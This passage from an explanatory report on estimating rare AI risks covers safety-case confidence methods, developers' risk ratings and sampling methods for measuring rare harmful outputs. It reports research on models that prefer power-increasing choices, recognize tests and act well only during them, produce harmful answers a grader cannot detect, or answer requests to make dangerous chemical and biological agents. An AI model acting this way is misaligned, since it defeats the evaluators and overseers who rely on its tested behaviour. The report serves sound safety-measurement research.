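Reproducibility still helps an auditor find out what an estimate depends on. The auditor can change one fact in the prompt and ask again, while a human expert would remember the first answer. Lorenz and Fritz did this with a study of rising sea levels. When they added measurements made after the original study, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11 to 28 percent. The estimates therefore respond to evidence, but Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that the change was the right size.

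### When better models make worse forecasts

Good average performance can hide large errors about extreme outcomes. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models to forecast quantities whose growth accelerates and may then suddenly stop, such as infections in an epidemic. For each quantity, the models estimated five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. The 90th percentile is the value that the result has a 90 percent chance of falling below.

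The first test used a computer strategy game in which civilizations compete for territory and wealth. Among 28 models, the more capable ones tended to make better short-range forecasts, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between general ability and accuracy. At the longest range the correlation was −0.42, so the more capable models tended to do worse.

To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues generated artificial data. When infections grew exponentially before falling, more capable models again did worse (−0.62). When infections grew linearly before a similar drop, more capable models did better (0.61). The more capable models raised their 90th percentile to follow the exponential growth but left their low estimates about where they were. When growth stopped, their high estimates were far too high.

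The same pattern appeared in data on COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation. Merrill and colleagues chose those cases because they knew the growth had ended, so the cases don't show how often models fail this way in practice. Measles is a fairer test, because the researchers used every suitable American outbreak season from 1928 to 1962, regardless of severity. The correlation 20 weeks ahead was −0.41. Influenza, which grows less explosively, did not show the effect.

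Having the relevant information didn't always improve the models' forecasts. When asked directly about episodes of hyperinflation, models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. In forecasting 1980s Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could stop the inflation but still extrapolated the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

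Ordinary scoring hid the problem. Most tests of AI forecasters ask whether a quantity will pass one threshold and use the Brier score. Suppose two models both give a 30 percent chance that an outbreak will exceed 1,000 cases, and it ends with 400. Their Brier scores are identical. But if the first model's 90th percentile was 5,000 cases and the second's was 500,000, the second made a much larger error. Merrill and colleagues therefore also used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier score over all possible thresholds:

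CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the result will be at most z, y is the actual result, and the bracket equals 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. In the part of this score for the 90th percentile, the penalty for an estimate that is too high is a tenth of the overshoot. The penalty is 460 for the first model and almost 50,000 for the second.

More capable models tended to be more accurate on yes-or-no questions about the same strategy games, with a correlation of 0.45. A buyer who looked only at accuracy on those questions would choose the models that made the worst long-range forecasts of the quantities themselves.

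The study shows that a model can be capable in general, or score well on ordinary forecasting questions, and still handle unlikely outcomes badly. It doesn't show that a model's one-in-a-million estimate is likely to be too low, because these models overestimated extreme outcomes. The higher estimates were even an advantage in the most severe measles seasons. The 90th percentile is also not very extreme, since one result in ten should exceed it.

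### Below one percent

The successful tests of simulated panels all involve probabilities much larger than one in a million. Two of the three task sets that Lorenz and Fritz used contain only 40 tasks each, so the smallest success rate above zero is 2.5 percent. The third contains 1,507, and by the rule of three, an agent that solves none of them could still have a true success rate of 0.2 percent. The difference between 1 in 10,000 and one in a million is about 0.01 percentage points, roughly 500 times smaller than the panels' average error, so a panel that could not tell these two probabilities apart would have done just as well.

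Skill at estimating ordinary probabilities can still help with small ones when a risk can be divided into steps. Murray and colleagues calculate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of its steps, much as reactor engineers do for accidents. If a panel put each of ten steps 6 percent too high, the product would be about 79 percent too high, which is a small error compared with a factor of 100. The method works only if the analysts have thought of every step and the panel allows for anything that affects several steps at once.

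Direct tests of models' probability estimates below 1 percent are hard to find. One of the closest, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), asked 19 models to turn phrases such as "very unlikely" into numbers. The models put the phrases in the same order as people do, but gave somewhat higher numbers for "unlikely" and "improbable". They had to answer in whole numbers from 0 to 100, so they could express one in a million only as 0 or 1 percent. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) studied how chatbots interpret words such as "rare" when describing medical risks. Both studies concern the meaning of words, which a model could understand without being able to tell how likely a particular event is.

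Asking models about well-known small risks, such as death by lightning, would not settle the matter either, because a model may have read the answer. *OptimismBench* (2026) shows how much having the answer matters. All 16 models repeated the relevant probability exactly when a scenario stated it, but when they had to infer it, 14 were too optimistic and two were too pessimistic.

Models may also have trouble with tiny numbers, whether or not they describe risks, because such numbers rarely appear in writing. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* found that models make more mistakes when the correct answer is a piece of text that rarely occurs. "5 percent" is much more common than "0.00037 percent", so a model might tend to give the more common figure, although the study did not test this.

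A proper test would need new situations with known probabilities and a suitable score. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which concerns rare outputs of the models themselves, recommends a score that works across many orders of magnitude, can penalize underestimates and overestimates differently, and still gives a result when the estimate is exactly zero. For the situations, researchers could use the strategy game that Merrill and colleagues used, saving a game at one point, replaying it many times from there and counting how often a rare event follows. About 30,000 replays without the event would rule out a probability of 1 in 10,000, and a model that had estimated one in a million would have passed the test. No simulated panel described here has faced such a test.

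## Elicited confidence in AI safety cases

Barrett and colleagues built their simulated panel for a study of how confident anyone can be in a safety case, a developer's argument that its model is safe. A manager or regulator has to decide whether that argument is strong enough to justify releasing the model.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts with a top-level claim, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The developer breaks this into narrower claims until evidence, such as a test result, can support each one directly. Side-claims state the conditions under which a step in the argument holds. For example, a successful shutdown drill shows that staff would take a model offline in an emergency, but only if the drill was realistic.

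A defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, that the evidence for it is poor, or that the evidence is sound but does not support the claim. In the third case, for example, a shutdown drill may have taken place as reported, but it is a poor guide to what managers would do in a real emergency if they have ignored shutdown procedures under commercial pressure before.

Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the safety engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), reviewers first check that each claim follows from the claims below it, and then search for defeaters. The developer must refute each defeater, change the system or the argument to remove it, or show that the remaining risk is negligible. Confidence is estimated as a probability only after these steps are complete.

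The method was made for systems such as flight controls and reactor protection. Bloomfield and Rushby say that justified confidence requires a "near-complete understanding" of how the system works, which AI developers don't have.

### A number inside the claim or outside it

A safety case can include a probability in a claim, for example that a system fails on fewer than one in a million demands. The evidence then has to support that rate. Assessors can also give a probability that the claim itself is true. Some cases need both. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives the example of 95 percent confidence that a system's reliability is better than "three nines", or 99.9 percent.

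Barrett and colleagues compare the outside number to a weather forecaster's record. If a forecaster's predictions of sun are right 19 times out of 20, we can be 95 percent confident in the next one. AI safety cases have no comparable record, so someone has to supply the 95 percent by judgment.

Developers can be more confident in a safety claim if it allows a higher probability of harm. It is hard to be confident that a model poses no cyber risk, but easier to be confident that the probability of damage above some amount is below 1 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend stating the probability in the claim when its value matters, so that the argument has to justify it.

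If someone is 95 percent confident that a risk is at most one in a million, the worst-case bound of Bishop and colleagues on the overall risk is about 5 percent, not one in a million.

### Seven components

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on part of a safety case about cyber misuse. The claim is that the developer can detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Doing so involves three steps, each of which needs both evidence and a side-claim. The confidence figures are invented for illustration.

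| Step | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revise the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Take the model offline within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

The seventh component is a side-claim, held with 80 percent confidence, that the steps follow one another without delay.

Assurance 2.0 originally offered two ways to combine such figures. With c₁ to cₙ for the confidence in each component, the product method gives

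c = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ.

The sum of doubts adds up the doubt in each component, which is 1 minus the confidence, and gives a lower limit:

c ≥ 1 − [(1 − c₁) + (1 − c₂) + … + (1 − cₙ)].

Here the product is about 17 percent. The doubts add up to 150 percent, so the lower limit is zero.

Barrett and colleagues then asked how confident an assessor would have to be in each of the seven components to reach 95 percent confidence overall. If the assessor is equally confident in each, the product method requires p⁷ = 0.95, so p is 99.27 percent. The sum of doubts allows a total doubt of 5 percent, or 0.71 percent each, so p is 99.29 percent. They doubt that anyone could justify so much confidence in a forecast such as whether executives would switch off a profitable product. A complete safety case is much larger, and with 100 components, each would need about 99.95 percent confidence.

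For an overall doubt of one in a million, each of the seven components could have a doubt of only about 1 in 7 million, which means a confidence of 99.99999 percent. One way to see what this demands is a measure of the weight of evidence that Bloomfield and Rushby take from the wartime codebreaker I. J. Good:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)],

where C is the claim and E the evidence. An assessor who starts with even odds and wants to end with a doubt of 1 in 7 million needs evidence about seven million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A single test could provide this only if it wrongly gave the all-clear less than once in seven million times, including through bugs and clerical errors.

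Assessors may not have a way to express such confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a verbal scale in which "very confident" means 99 percent and "certain" means 100 percent, with nothing in between. Overall confidence in an argument with seven components is then 93 percent if each is rated "very confident" and 100 percent if each is rated "certain".

### Could redundancy rescue the number?

Barrett and colleagues caution that their result applies to an argument that needs every component and treats the components as independent. The three steps are probably not independent, because the same team and budget may support all of them.

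They list independence as an assumption of both formulas, but only the product method needs it, because the sum of the doubts is an upper limit on the total doubt even when the components are dependent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, add that the product is exact for the three steps in this example if each confidence figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

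Dependence between components does little to make an extreme figure easier to justify, because an argument that needs all its components can't be more certain than its weakest one. Even if all seven always succeeded or failed together, the doubt about each could be no more than one in a million, instead of one in 7 million.

Supporting the same claim with several different arguments is more promising. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of showing that a program has no unreachable code. Tests leave a 5 percent doubt, and a separate analysis of the code leaves 10 percent. If the two methods fail independently, the doubt falls to

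0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005,

or half a percent. They then multiply the resulting 99.5 percent by 90 percent confidence that the methods really are independent and sufficient, which gives just under 90 percent. This is lower than the 95 percent from testing alone, so the second method seems to have made things worse. The calculation is too harsh if the only worry is a shared blind spot, because the tests would still justify 95 percent in that case. Allowing for this, the doubt is about 1 percent, so the second method has cut it by a factor of five.

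Suppose a developer supports each of the seven components with three arguments. If the arguments are independent, each needs only about 99.5 percent confidence, instead of 99.99999 percent, to bring the overall doubt down to one in a million. But three arguments that always succeed or fail together are worth no more than one. If there is a 1 percent chance, for each component, that its arguments are linked in this way, the overall doubt rises to about 1 in 2,700. To keep such links from adding more than one in a million, their probability would have to be below about 1 in 37,000 for each component, and someone would have to judge that extreme probability too.

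An AI model that recognizes tests and behaves well during them could link arguments in this way, because it would undermine every argument that relies on its behaviour in tests.

### Different rules, different answers

In 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the product of confidences and the sum of doubts for general use. Both formulas ignore why the claims support the conclusion. They also penalize thoroughness, because every added claim lowers the calculated confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby now choose a rule to fit the structure of each step in the argument. The table applies some of these rules to three claims held with 90, 85 and 80 percent confidence.

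| How the claims support the conclusion | Overall confidence |
|---|---|
| It needs all three, and they may be dependent | at least 55% |
| It needs all three, and they are independent | 61% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the risk | 85% |
| They all address the same doubts | 90% |
| Each addresses the whole risk, and they fail independently | 99.7% |

The remaining doubt ranges from 45 percent to 0.3 percent, a factor of 150, even though the three judgments are the same. A reader who sees only the final figure can't tell how much of it comes from the experts and how much from the rule.

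### What developers publish

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores these frameworks on 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18 percent. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than this in practice.

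No company stated the risk it would tolerate as a combination of severity and probability. Some specified only the severity. xAI set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, and OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Without a maximum probability for such harm, nobody can say whether an estimate of one in a million, or even one in a thousand, meets the company's standard.

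The companies also set no measurable targets for their safeguards, such as a success rate below 1 percent for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions). The difficulty of estimating extreme probabilities can't explain this omission. By the rule of three, about 300 attempts with no successes would support that target, provided the attempts were independent and represented what attackers would try.

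Anthropic publishes overall risk ratings in words. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used almost the same words in a 2026 report on its model Claude Opus 4.6.

METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed that report and agreed with the rating, but considered several of the supporting claims weak. It worried that the model might have recognized some of the tests. METR would also have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such a record is good evidence against frequent serious failures but very weak evidence about rare ones. Two parties may also agree on the wording of a rating but disagree about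 the risk. If one takes "very low" to mean 1 in 10,000 and the other one in a million, their estimates differ by a factor of 100.

Reviewers can still challenge an argument that concludes with a verbal rating rather than a number. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported another "very low" rating, this one for catastrophic risk from AI that automates research and development.

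Anthropic revised some of its risk ratings in August 2026, including the rating for misaligned models, which it raised from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed this increase to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The rating therefore moved in the right direction in response to new evidence, but checking whether it moved by a sensible amount requires knowing how much riskier "low" is than "very low".

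Another change concerned chemical and biological weapons. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters that it had not noticed for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the gap affected platforms where contractors gave feedback on the models. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but it retroactively raised its February rating from "very low" to "low". The February report had not considered those platforms as a source of risk.

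People writing a safety case can state their doubts about every component they have listed and still leave out the one that matters. Mechanics who saw a shortened fault tree made the same kind of mistake. Anthropic drew a similar lesson after discovering an issue, writing that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

### Are the numbers worth having?

The best argument for numerical confidence estimates is that they help a developer decide what to investigate first. In the cyber case, one defeater is that attackers have sometimes kept new methods hidden for weeks, which weakens the case for monitoring. Another is that managers may not follow the shutdown procedure. Barrett and colleagues suppose that refuting the first would raise confidence in the detection evidence from 60 to 85 percent, which would raise total confidence from 17 to 25 percent. Refuting the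 second would raise confidence in the shutdown evidence from 80 to 90 percent, but total confidence only to 20 percent.

This ranking is more trustworthy than the totals because, under the product method, it doesn't depend on the confidence in the other components. Refuting the first defeater always multiplies the total by 1.42, and refuting the second always multiplies it by 1.125. Bloomfield and Rushby also say that the absolute values "carry little significance" and recommend using them for comparisons.

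Barrett and colleagues also propose a score for prioritizing defeaters. They add the probability that a defeater holds up to the gain in confidence, then divide by the effort needed to investigate it. In their example the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.65, while the gains are only 0.08 and 0.03, so the gains hardly affect the score. They advise developers to check how much the ranking depends on the weights.

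Numbers can also prevent misunderstandings. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, when officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. They also acknowledge the danger of false precision, such as in the Space Shuttle managers' risk estimates.

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reduce the details of an argument to a single number. One alternative is to count how many known defeaters the developer has resolved, such as seven out of eight, without treating the result as a probability. This avoids false precision, but the count doesn't show whether an unresolved defeater is trivial or fatal.

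The formulas for calculating confidence can also mislead. Two NASA researchers, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, examined 12 proposed methods and found that all could give implausible results. In one example, when confidence that a list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9 percent to 0.01 percent, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90 to 86 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their logical check would reject such an argument before anyone calculated a probability. This is a fair defence of their method, but it relies on reviewers noticing that the list is incomplete.

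A required confidence level also puts pressure on the people who estimate it. Suppose a regulator demands 95 percent confidence and a safety case reaches 93. The developer could look for better evidence, but it could also delete a claim or raise a few judgments by half a percentage point. Assurance 2.0 allows assessors to override calculated values, and Barrett and colleagues warn that such adjustments are subjective. The temptation is greater with a target of one in a million, because no feasible test could show that an assessor should have written 99.99 percent instead of 99.99999.

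Barrett and colleagues expect developers to argue for their own systems, as a defence lawyer argues for a client, and therefore want outsiders to look for defeaters. They cite an external review of a missile defence system, which found that it might launch by accident. Someone involved in the review attributed the finding partly to the reviewers having no strong inclination to confirm that the system was safe.

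## Measuring rare failures of a model directly

Some one-in-a-million rates don't depend on anyone's opinion. A developer can ask a language model a million questions and count the bad answers, whereas nobody can put a reactor through a million emergencies. Developers can also calculate some probabilities without waiting for the event. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a sentence has 20 tokens and each has a 50 percent chance, the model would write it about once in a million tries, and a developer can calculate that from a single run.

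A failure such as "gives dangerous instructions" is harder to measure, because countless different sentences would count and nobody can list them all. The developer then has to sample answers. Measuring a small rate p with a standard error of ε takes about

n = p / ε²

runs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, give the example of a model that fails once in 100,000 times. Measuring that rate with a standard error of 10 percent takes ten million runs. For a rate of one in a million, it takes 100 million. (By the rule of three, three million clean runs would show that the rate is below one in a million, but not what it is.) Researchers have found several ways to manage with far fewer.

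### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A model can refuse two queries on the first try but, over many tries, give a bad answer to one once in 100 tries and to the other once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this rate the query's elicitation probability. It measures how often a query produces bad behaviour in a model and, despite its name, is not an elicited judgment.

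Much of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a small test will probably miss them. Jones and colleagues predict them with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Let pₙ be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. They assume, with some support from the theory, that for large n

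−ln pₙ = C · n^(−k),

where C and k are constants. The developer estimates the constants from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, then puts in a larger n. In the following made-up example, a developer has tested 1,000 queries. To keep it simple, the forecast uses only two points.

| Queries this bad or worse | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | measured |
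| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 15 | forecast |

No query in this test would have looked dangerous, yet the forecast is that a deployment with a million queries will include one that elicits the failure about 1 time in 15. This forecast depends on very few measurements. If the worst test query had elicited the failure with a probability of 1 in 32,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast would fall to 1 in 81.

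To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability that a Claude model would answer with one fixed sentence of instructions, which takes only one run per query. Using 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time, but some missed by much more, and the average error was a factor of about 50. They were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries.

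The shape of the curve mattered even more in a test of misaligned choices. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer would, for example, increase the model's power. They forecast how often the instructions that set up the model for a job would lead it to prefer such an answer. The forecasts used only tests in which the model had never preferred one. On average, the extreme value forecasts were off by a factor of about 11, and the bell curve forecasts by a factor of more than 12,000.

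Risk can also build up when no single query is very dangerous. The chance of at least one bad answer to n queries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

so 100,000 queries with elicitation probabilities of one in a million give a total chance of about 10 percent. Jones and colleagues expect their forecasts to work for billions of queries too, but their own checks stop at deployments about a thousand times larger than the test.

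### Reweighting the answers of an altered model

A single fixed sentence poorly represents all the harmful answers a model might give. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the probability of any harmful answer to a given query. The researchers first asked five small open models each of 313 harmful questions 10,000 times and used a separate model to grade the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6 percent of the questions harmfully. Over 10,000 tries per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them.

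Asking every question 10,000 times is expensive, so they used importance sampling, which makes a rare event common and then corrects for having done so. They altered each model so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled N answers from the altered version, and calculated

estimated rate = (1/N) · (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_N h_N).

Here h is 1 if the grader labels the answer harmful and 0 if not. The weight w is the probability that the original model would write exactly that answer, divided by the probability that the altered model would.

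Suppose the original model answers a question harmfully once in 10,000 times. The altered model does so half the time, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely as before. Each one therefore counts as only 1/5,000 of an answer. In a sample of 500, about 250 are harmful, and the estimate is

(250 × 1/5,000) / 500 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000, which is correct. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would contain no harmful ones 95 percent of the time.

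The method works badly if the altered model fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the original also gives another kind of harmful answer once in 5,000 answers, but the altered model gives it only once in 50,000. The true rate of harmful answers is then 3 in 10,000. About 99 percent of samples of 500 will contain none of the second kind, so the estimate will stay near 1 in 10,000. In the remaining 1 percent, such an answer has a weight of 10 and pushes the estimate up to about 2 percent. Nearly every estimate is therefore wrong, even though the average over many repetitions is right. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing many altered versions and choosing one whose harmful answers are close to the original's.

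Angell and colleagues' estimates generally agreed with the brute-force results while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for rates near 1 in 10,000. But the brute-force results are weak evidence at that rate, because 10,000 answers will contain only one harmful answer on average. Angell and colleagues also left out questions for which brute force found no harmful answers. Some of their estimates are far lower, down to 5 in a trillion, and the study includes no check of those.

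Small changes in wording could make the estimate millions of times higher. The estimate of 5 in a trillion was for Microsoft's Phi-4 model and a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each question 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. The most harmful rewording of this question raised the estimate to 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher. For Llama-3.1-8B and a question about spreading xenophobia, the estimate rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28 percent. These are the worst of 25 rewordings, so a typical one changes the rate less. Still, a tiny rate for one wording is hardly any evidence of how the model will respond when many people ask the same thing in their own words.

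Angell and colleagues therefore also looked at the whole set of 7,725 reworded questions. If a fraction F of queries have harmful-answer rates below some limit, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a rate above it is 1 − Fⁿ. Estimates from 30 percent of the reworded questions predicted this chance well for the other 70 percent. The split was random, so most of the original questions probably had rewordings in both parts, which makes the test easier than predicting a new topic.

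*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) steers the sampling without using an altered model. Its method cuts an answer at some point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours rare results. The results are then reweighted as before. The paper used this method to find hard-to-read stories from a tiny model trained on simple children's stories. With about the same computing effort as 4.2 million ordinary samples, the method could estimate probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than those samples could. The most extreme estimates could still change a lot with longer runs, though they were probably of the right order of magnitude.

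Methods for estimating the probability of rare events can be unreliable even when the events are only moderately rare. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) reports a test on an event whose probability ordinary sampling had put at about 1 in 11,000. Several versions of the paper's method were off by 11 to 45 percent on average. A rival method's estimates were 70 percent too high on average, even though 7.5 percent of its runs gave an estimate of zero.

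### Searching inputs and recombining activations

A developer may also want to know how often a randomly chosen input causes a failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton studied this using very simple models, which had only one, two or four layers (current models have dozens) and always output the most likely next token. The inputs were random strings of items such as English words or pieces of computer code. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each type and picked output tokens that appeared between once in 100,000 runs and once in a billion. They tried to estimate those rates with only 65,536 runs.

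One approach again uses importance sampling, this time over inputs. It searches for inputs that make the rare token more likely and weights each input by how often it would occur naturally. If the search finds no input that triggers the token, the estimate is zero.

The other approach uses the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing an input. It can give an estimate even when nobody has found an input that causes the failure. Wu and Hilton split the final activations into two parts, a and b, and assumed that these vary independently. They could then combine the a from one input with the b from another. Suppose a failure occurs when a + b is at least 10, and three inputs give these values:

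| Input | a | b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 7 |

None of the three fails, but one of the nine ways to combine an a with a b does (6 + 5 = 11), so the estimated failure rate is 1 in 9. In the same way, 65,536 real inputs give about 4.3 billion combinations. The weakness of this method is that it assumes a and b are independent. If a high a always comes with a low b, as in this table, the true rate may be zero. Reactor engineers face the same problem when they multiply the failure probabilities of safeguards that might fail from a common cause.

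In these tests, importance sampling was more accurate than recombining activations, and both were better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still think methods based on activations are promising, because searching for an input can be hopeless. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate because the function's outputs behave as if they were random.

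In July 2026, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeated the comparison on the same models and looked more closely at the rarest tokens. The methods that search for inputs often found none and gave estimates of zero. Recombining activations avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. The paper also introduced a method that approaches the failure in stages. It estimates how often activations that reach one stage also reach the next, then multiplies the results. Six stages with a probability of 1 in 10 each, for example, give one in a million. This method's estimates were centred closer to the truth but varied more from token to token.

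When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the staged method performed better for the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied for the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombining performed better because its errors were mostly overestimates. A developer looking for catastrophic failures might therefore sensibly prefer recombining, but would also have to investigate more false alarms.

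The reference values are uncertain too. A token with a true rate of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a standard error of about 48 percent. This is small compared with the errors of the methods, whose typical spread ranged from a factor of 4 to more than 1,000. The staged method may also find activations that no real text would produce. The paper recommends treating such estimates as diagnostic evidence rather than proof that a model is safe.

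Kim and colleagues applied importance sampling over inputs to larger models, using school mathematics problems whose names and numbers could be changed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling to reach the same precision. It needed so few because the failures were concentrated in a few inputs. In one problem about juggling balls, 82 percent of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a fraction in the question was 2/7. The paper's title refers to "five nines", or 99.999 percent accuracy, but most of the error rates they measured were between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. They left out problems on which a model failed too rarely to measure.

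### Models seen only from outside

Most of these methods need access to a model's weights or at least its output probabilities, which companies often keep private. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and answers. It uses a second, openly available model to turn random numbers into strings of 40 tokens. The researchers send these strings to the model they are testing, keep the 10% that produce the worst answers, vary those to get a new set, and repeat.

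They used it to find answers that run on far too long. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, a tenth of the first 1,000 prompts produced answers of at least 878 tokens. Varying those prompts raised the cutoff for the worst tenth to 1,719 tokens, and another round raised it to 8,118. In the last set, 33.5 percent of the answers reached the target of 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was

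0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335,

or about 1 in 3,000, from 3,700 evaluations. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was about 1 in 76.

Ordinary users don't send random strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues say their estimates don't show how common the behaviour is in deployment. Claude's safety filter blocked 73 percent of the first set of prompts, and using a different second model to generate the strings changed some estimates nearly a hundredfold. A fixed set of prompts still allows a fair comparison between models. Eshra and colleagues also note that OpenAI has a method for estimating failure rates in realistic simulated conversations, but that it becomes imprecise when failures are very rare.

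### How rare the tested events were

The table gives the rarest rates for which researchers could compare each method with a direct count.

| Study | What it measured | Rarest rates checked |
|---|---|---|
| Eshra and colleagues | Overlong or repetitive answers | No lower than about 1 in 4,000 |
| Kim and colleagues | Wrong answers to mathematics problems | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful answers from small open models | About 1 in 10,000 |
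| Jones and colleagues | Dangerous or misaligned behaviour in Claude models | About 1 query in 100,000 |
| Dorman and colleagues | Hard-to-read stories from a tiny model | Roughly 1 in a million |
| Wu and Hilton | Single tokens from models with up to four layers | 1 in a billion |

Researchers have checked rates of one in a million or lower only for tiny models and very simple events. For harmful answers from models that people use, the lowest rates they have checked are 10 to 100 times higher than that. A developer who reports a one-in-a-million rate of harmful answers from a current model is therefore using a method outside its tested range, much like a forecaster with a good record on elections who estimates the risk of extinction. The developer is still in a better position than the forecaster, because a company with enough computing power could check the estimate by running the model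 100 million times.

### The grader's own mistakes

Running a model more often doesn't help if the grader can't recognize failures reliably enough. Let p be the true failure rate, m the share of failures that the grader misses, and f the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. The share of all answers that it flags is

r = p(1 − m) + f(1 − p).

Suppose the grader wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000. In a million answers, it will flag about 1,000 from a model that never fails and about 1,001 from a model that fails once in a million times. That difference is too small to tell the two models apart, so this grader cannot by itself establish a failure rate of one in a million.

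Subtracting the grader's error rate, f, can reveal a difference of one in a million only if the standard error of f is no larger than that. By the formula n = p/ε², measuring f that precisely would take about a billion answers already known to be good. Importance sampling has the same problem, because the reweighting recovers the rate at which the grader flags the original model's answers, including good answers flagged by mistake.

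People can review the flagged answers. If a reviewer wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000, about one false alarm will remain per million answers, about as many as the real failures. A second careful reviewer could reduce the number further if the two don't make the same mistakes. But reviewers who see only flagged answers won't find failures the grader missed. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model might produce harmful answers that its grader can't detect.

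The lowest measured rates are for failures chosen to avoid grading errors because a computer can identify them with near certainty, such as a particular token or a readability score above a fixed limit. Identifying harmful advice or deception requires judgment, so the grader's error rate will often limit how low a rate can be measured before the cost of sampling does.

### What the measured rate leaves out

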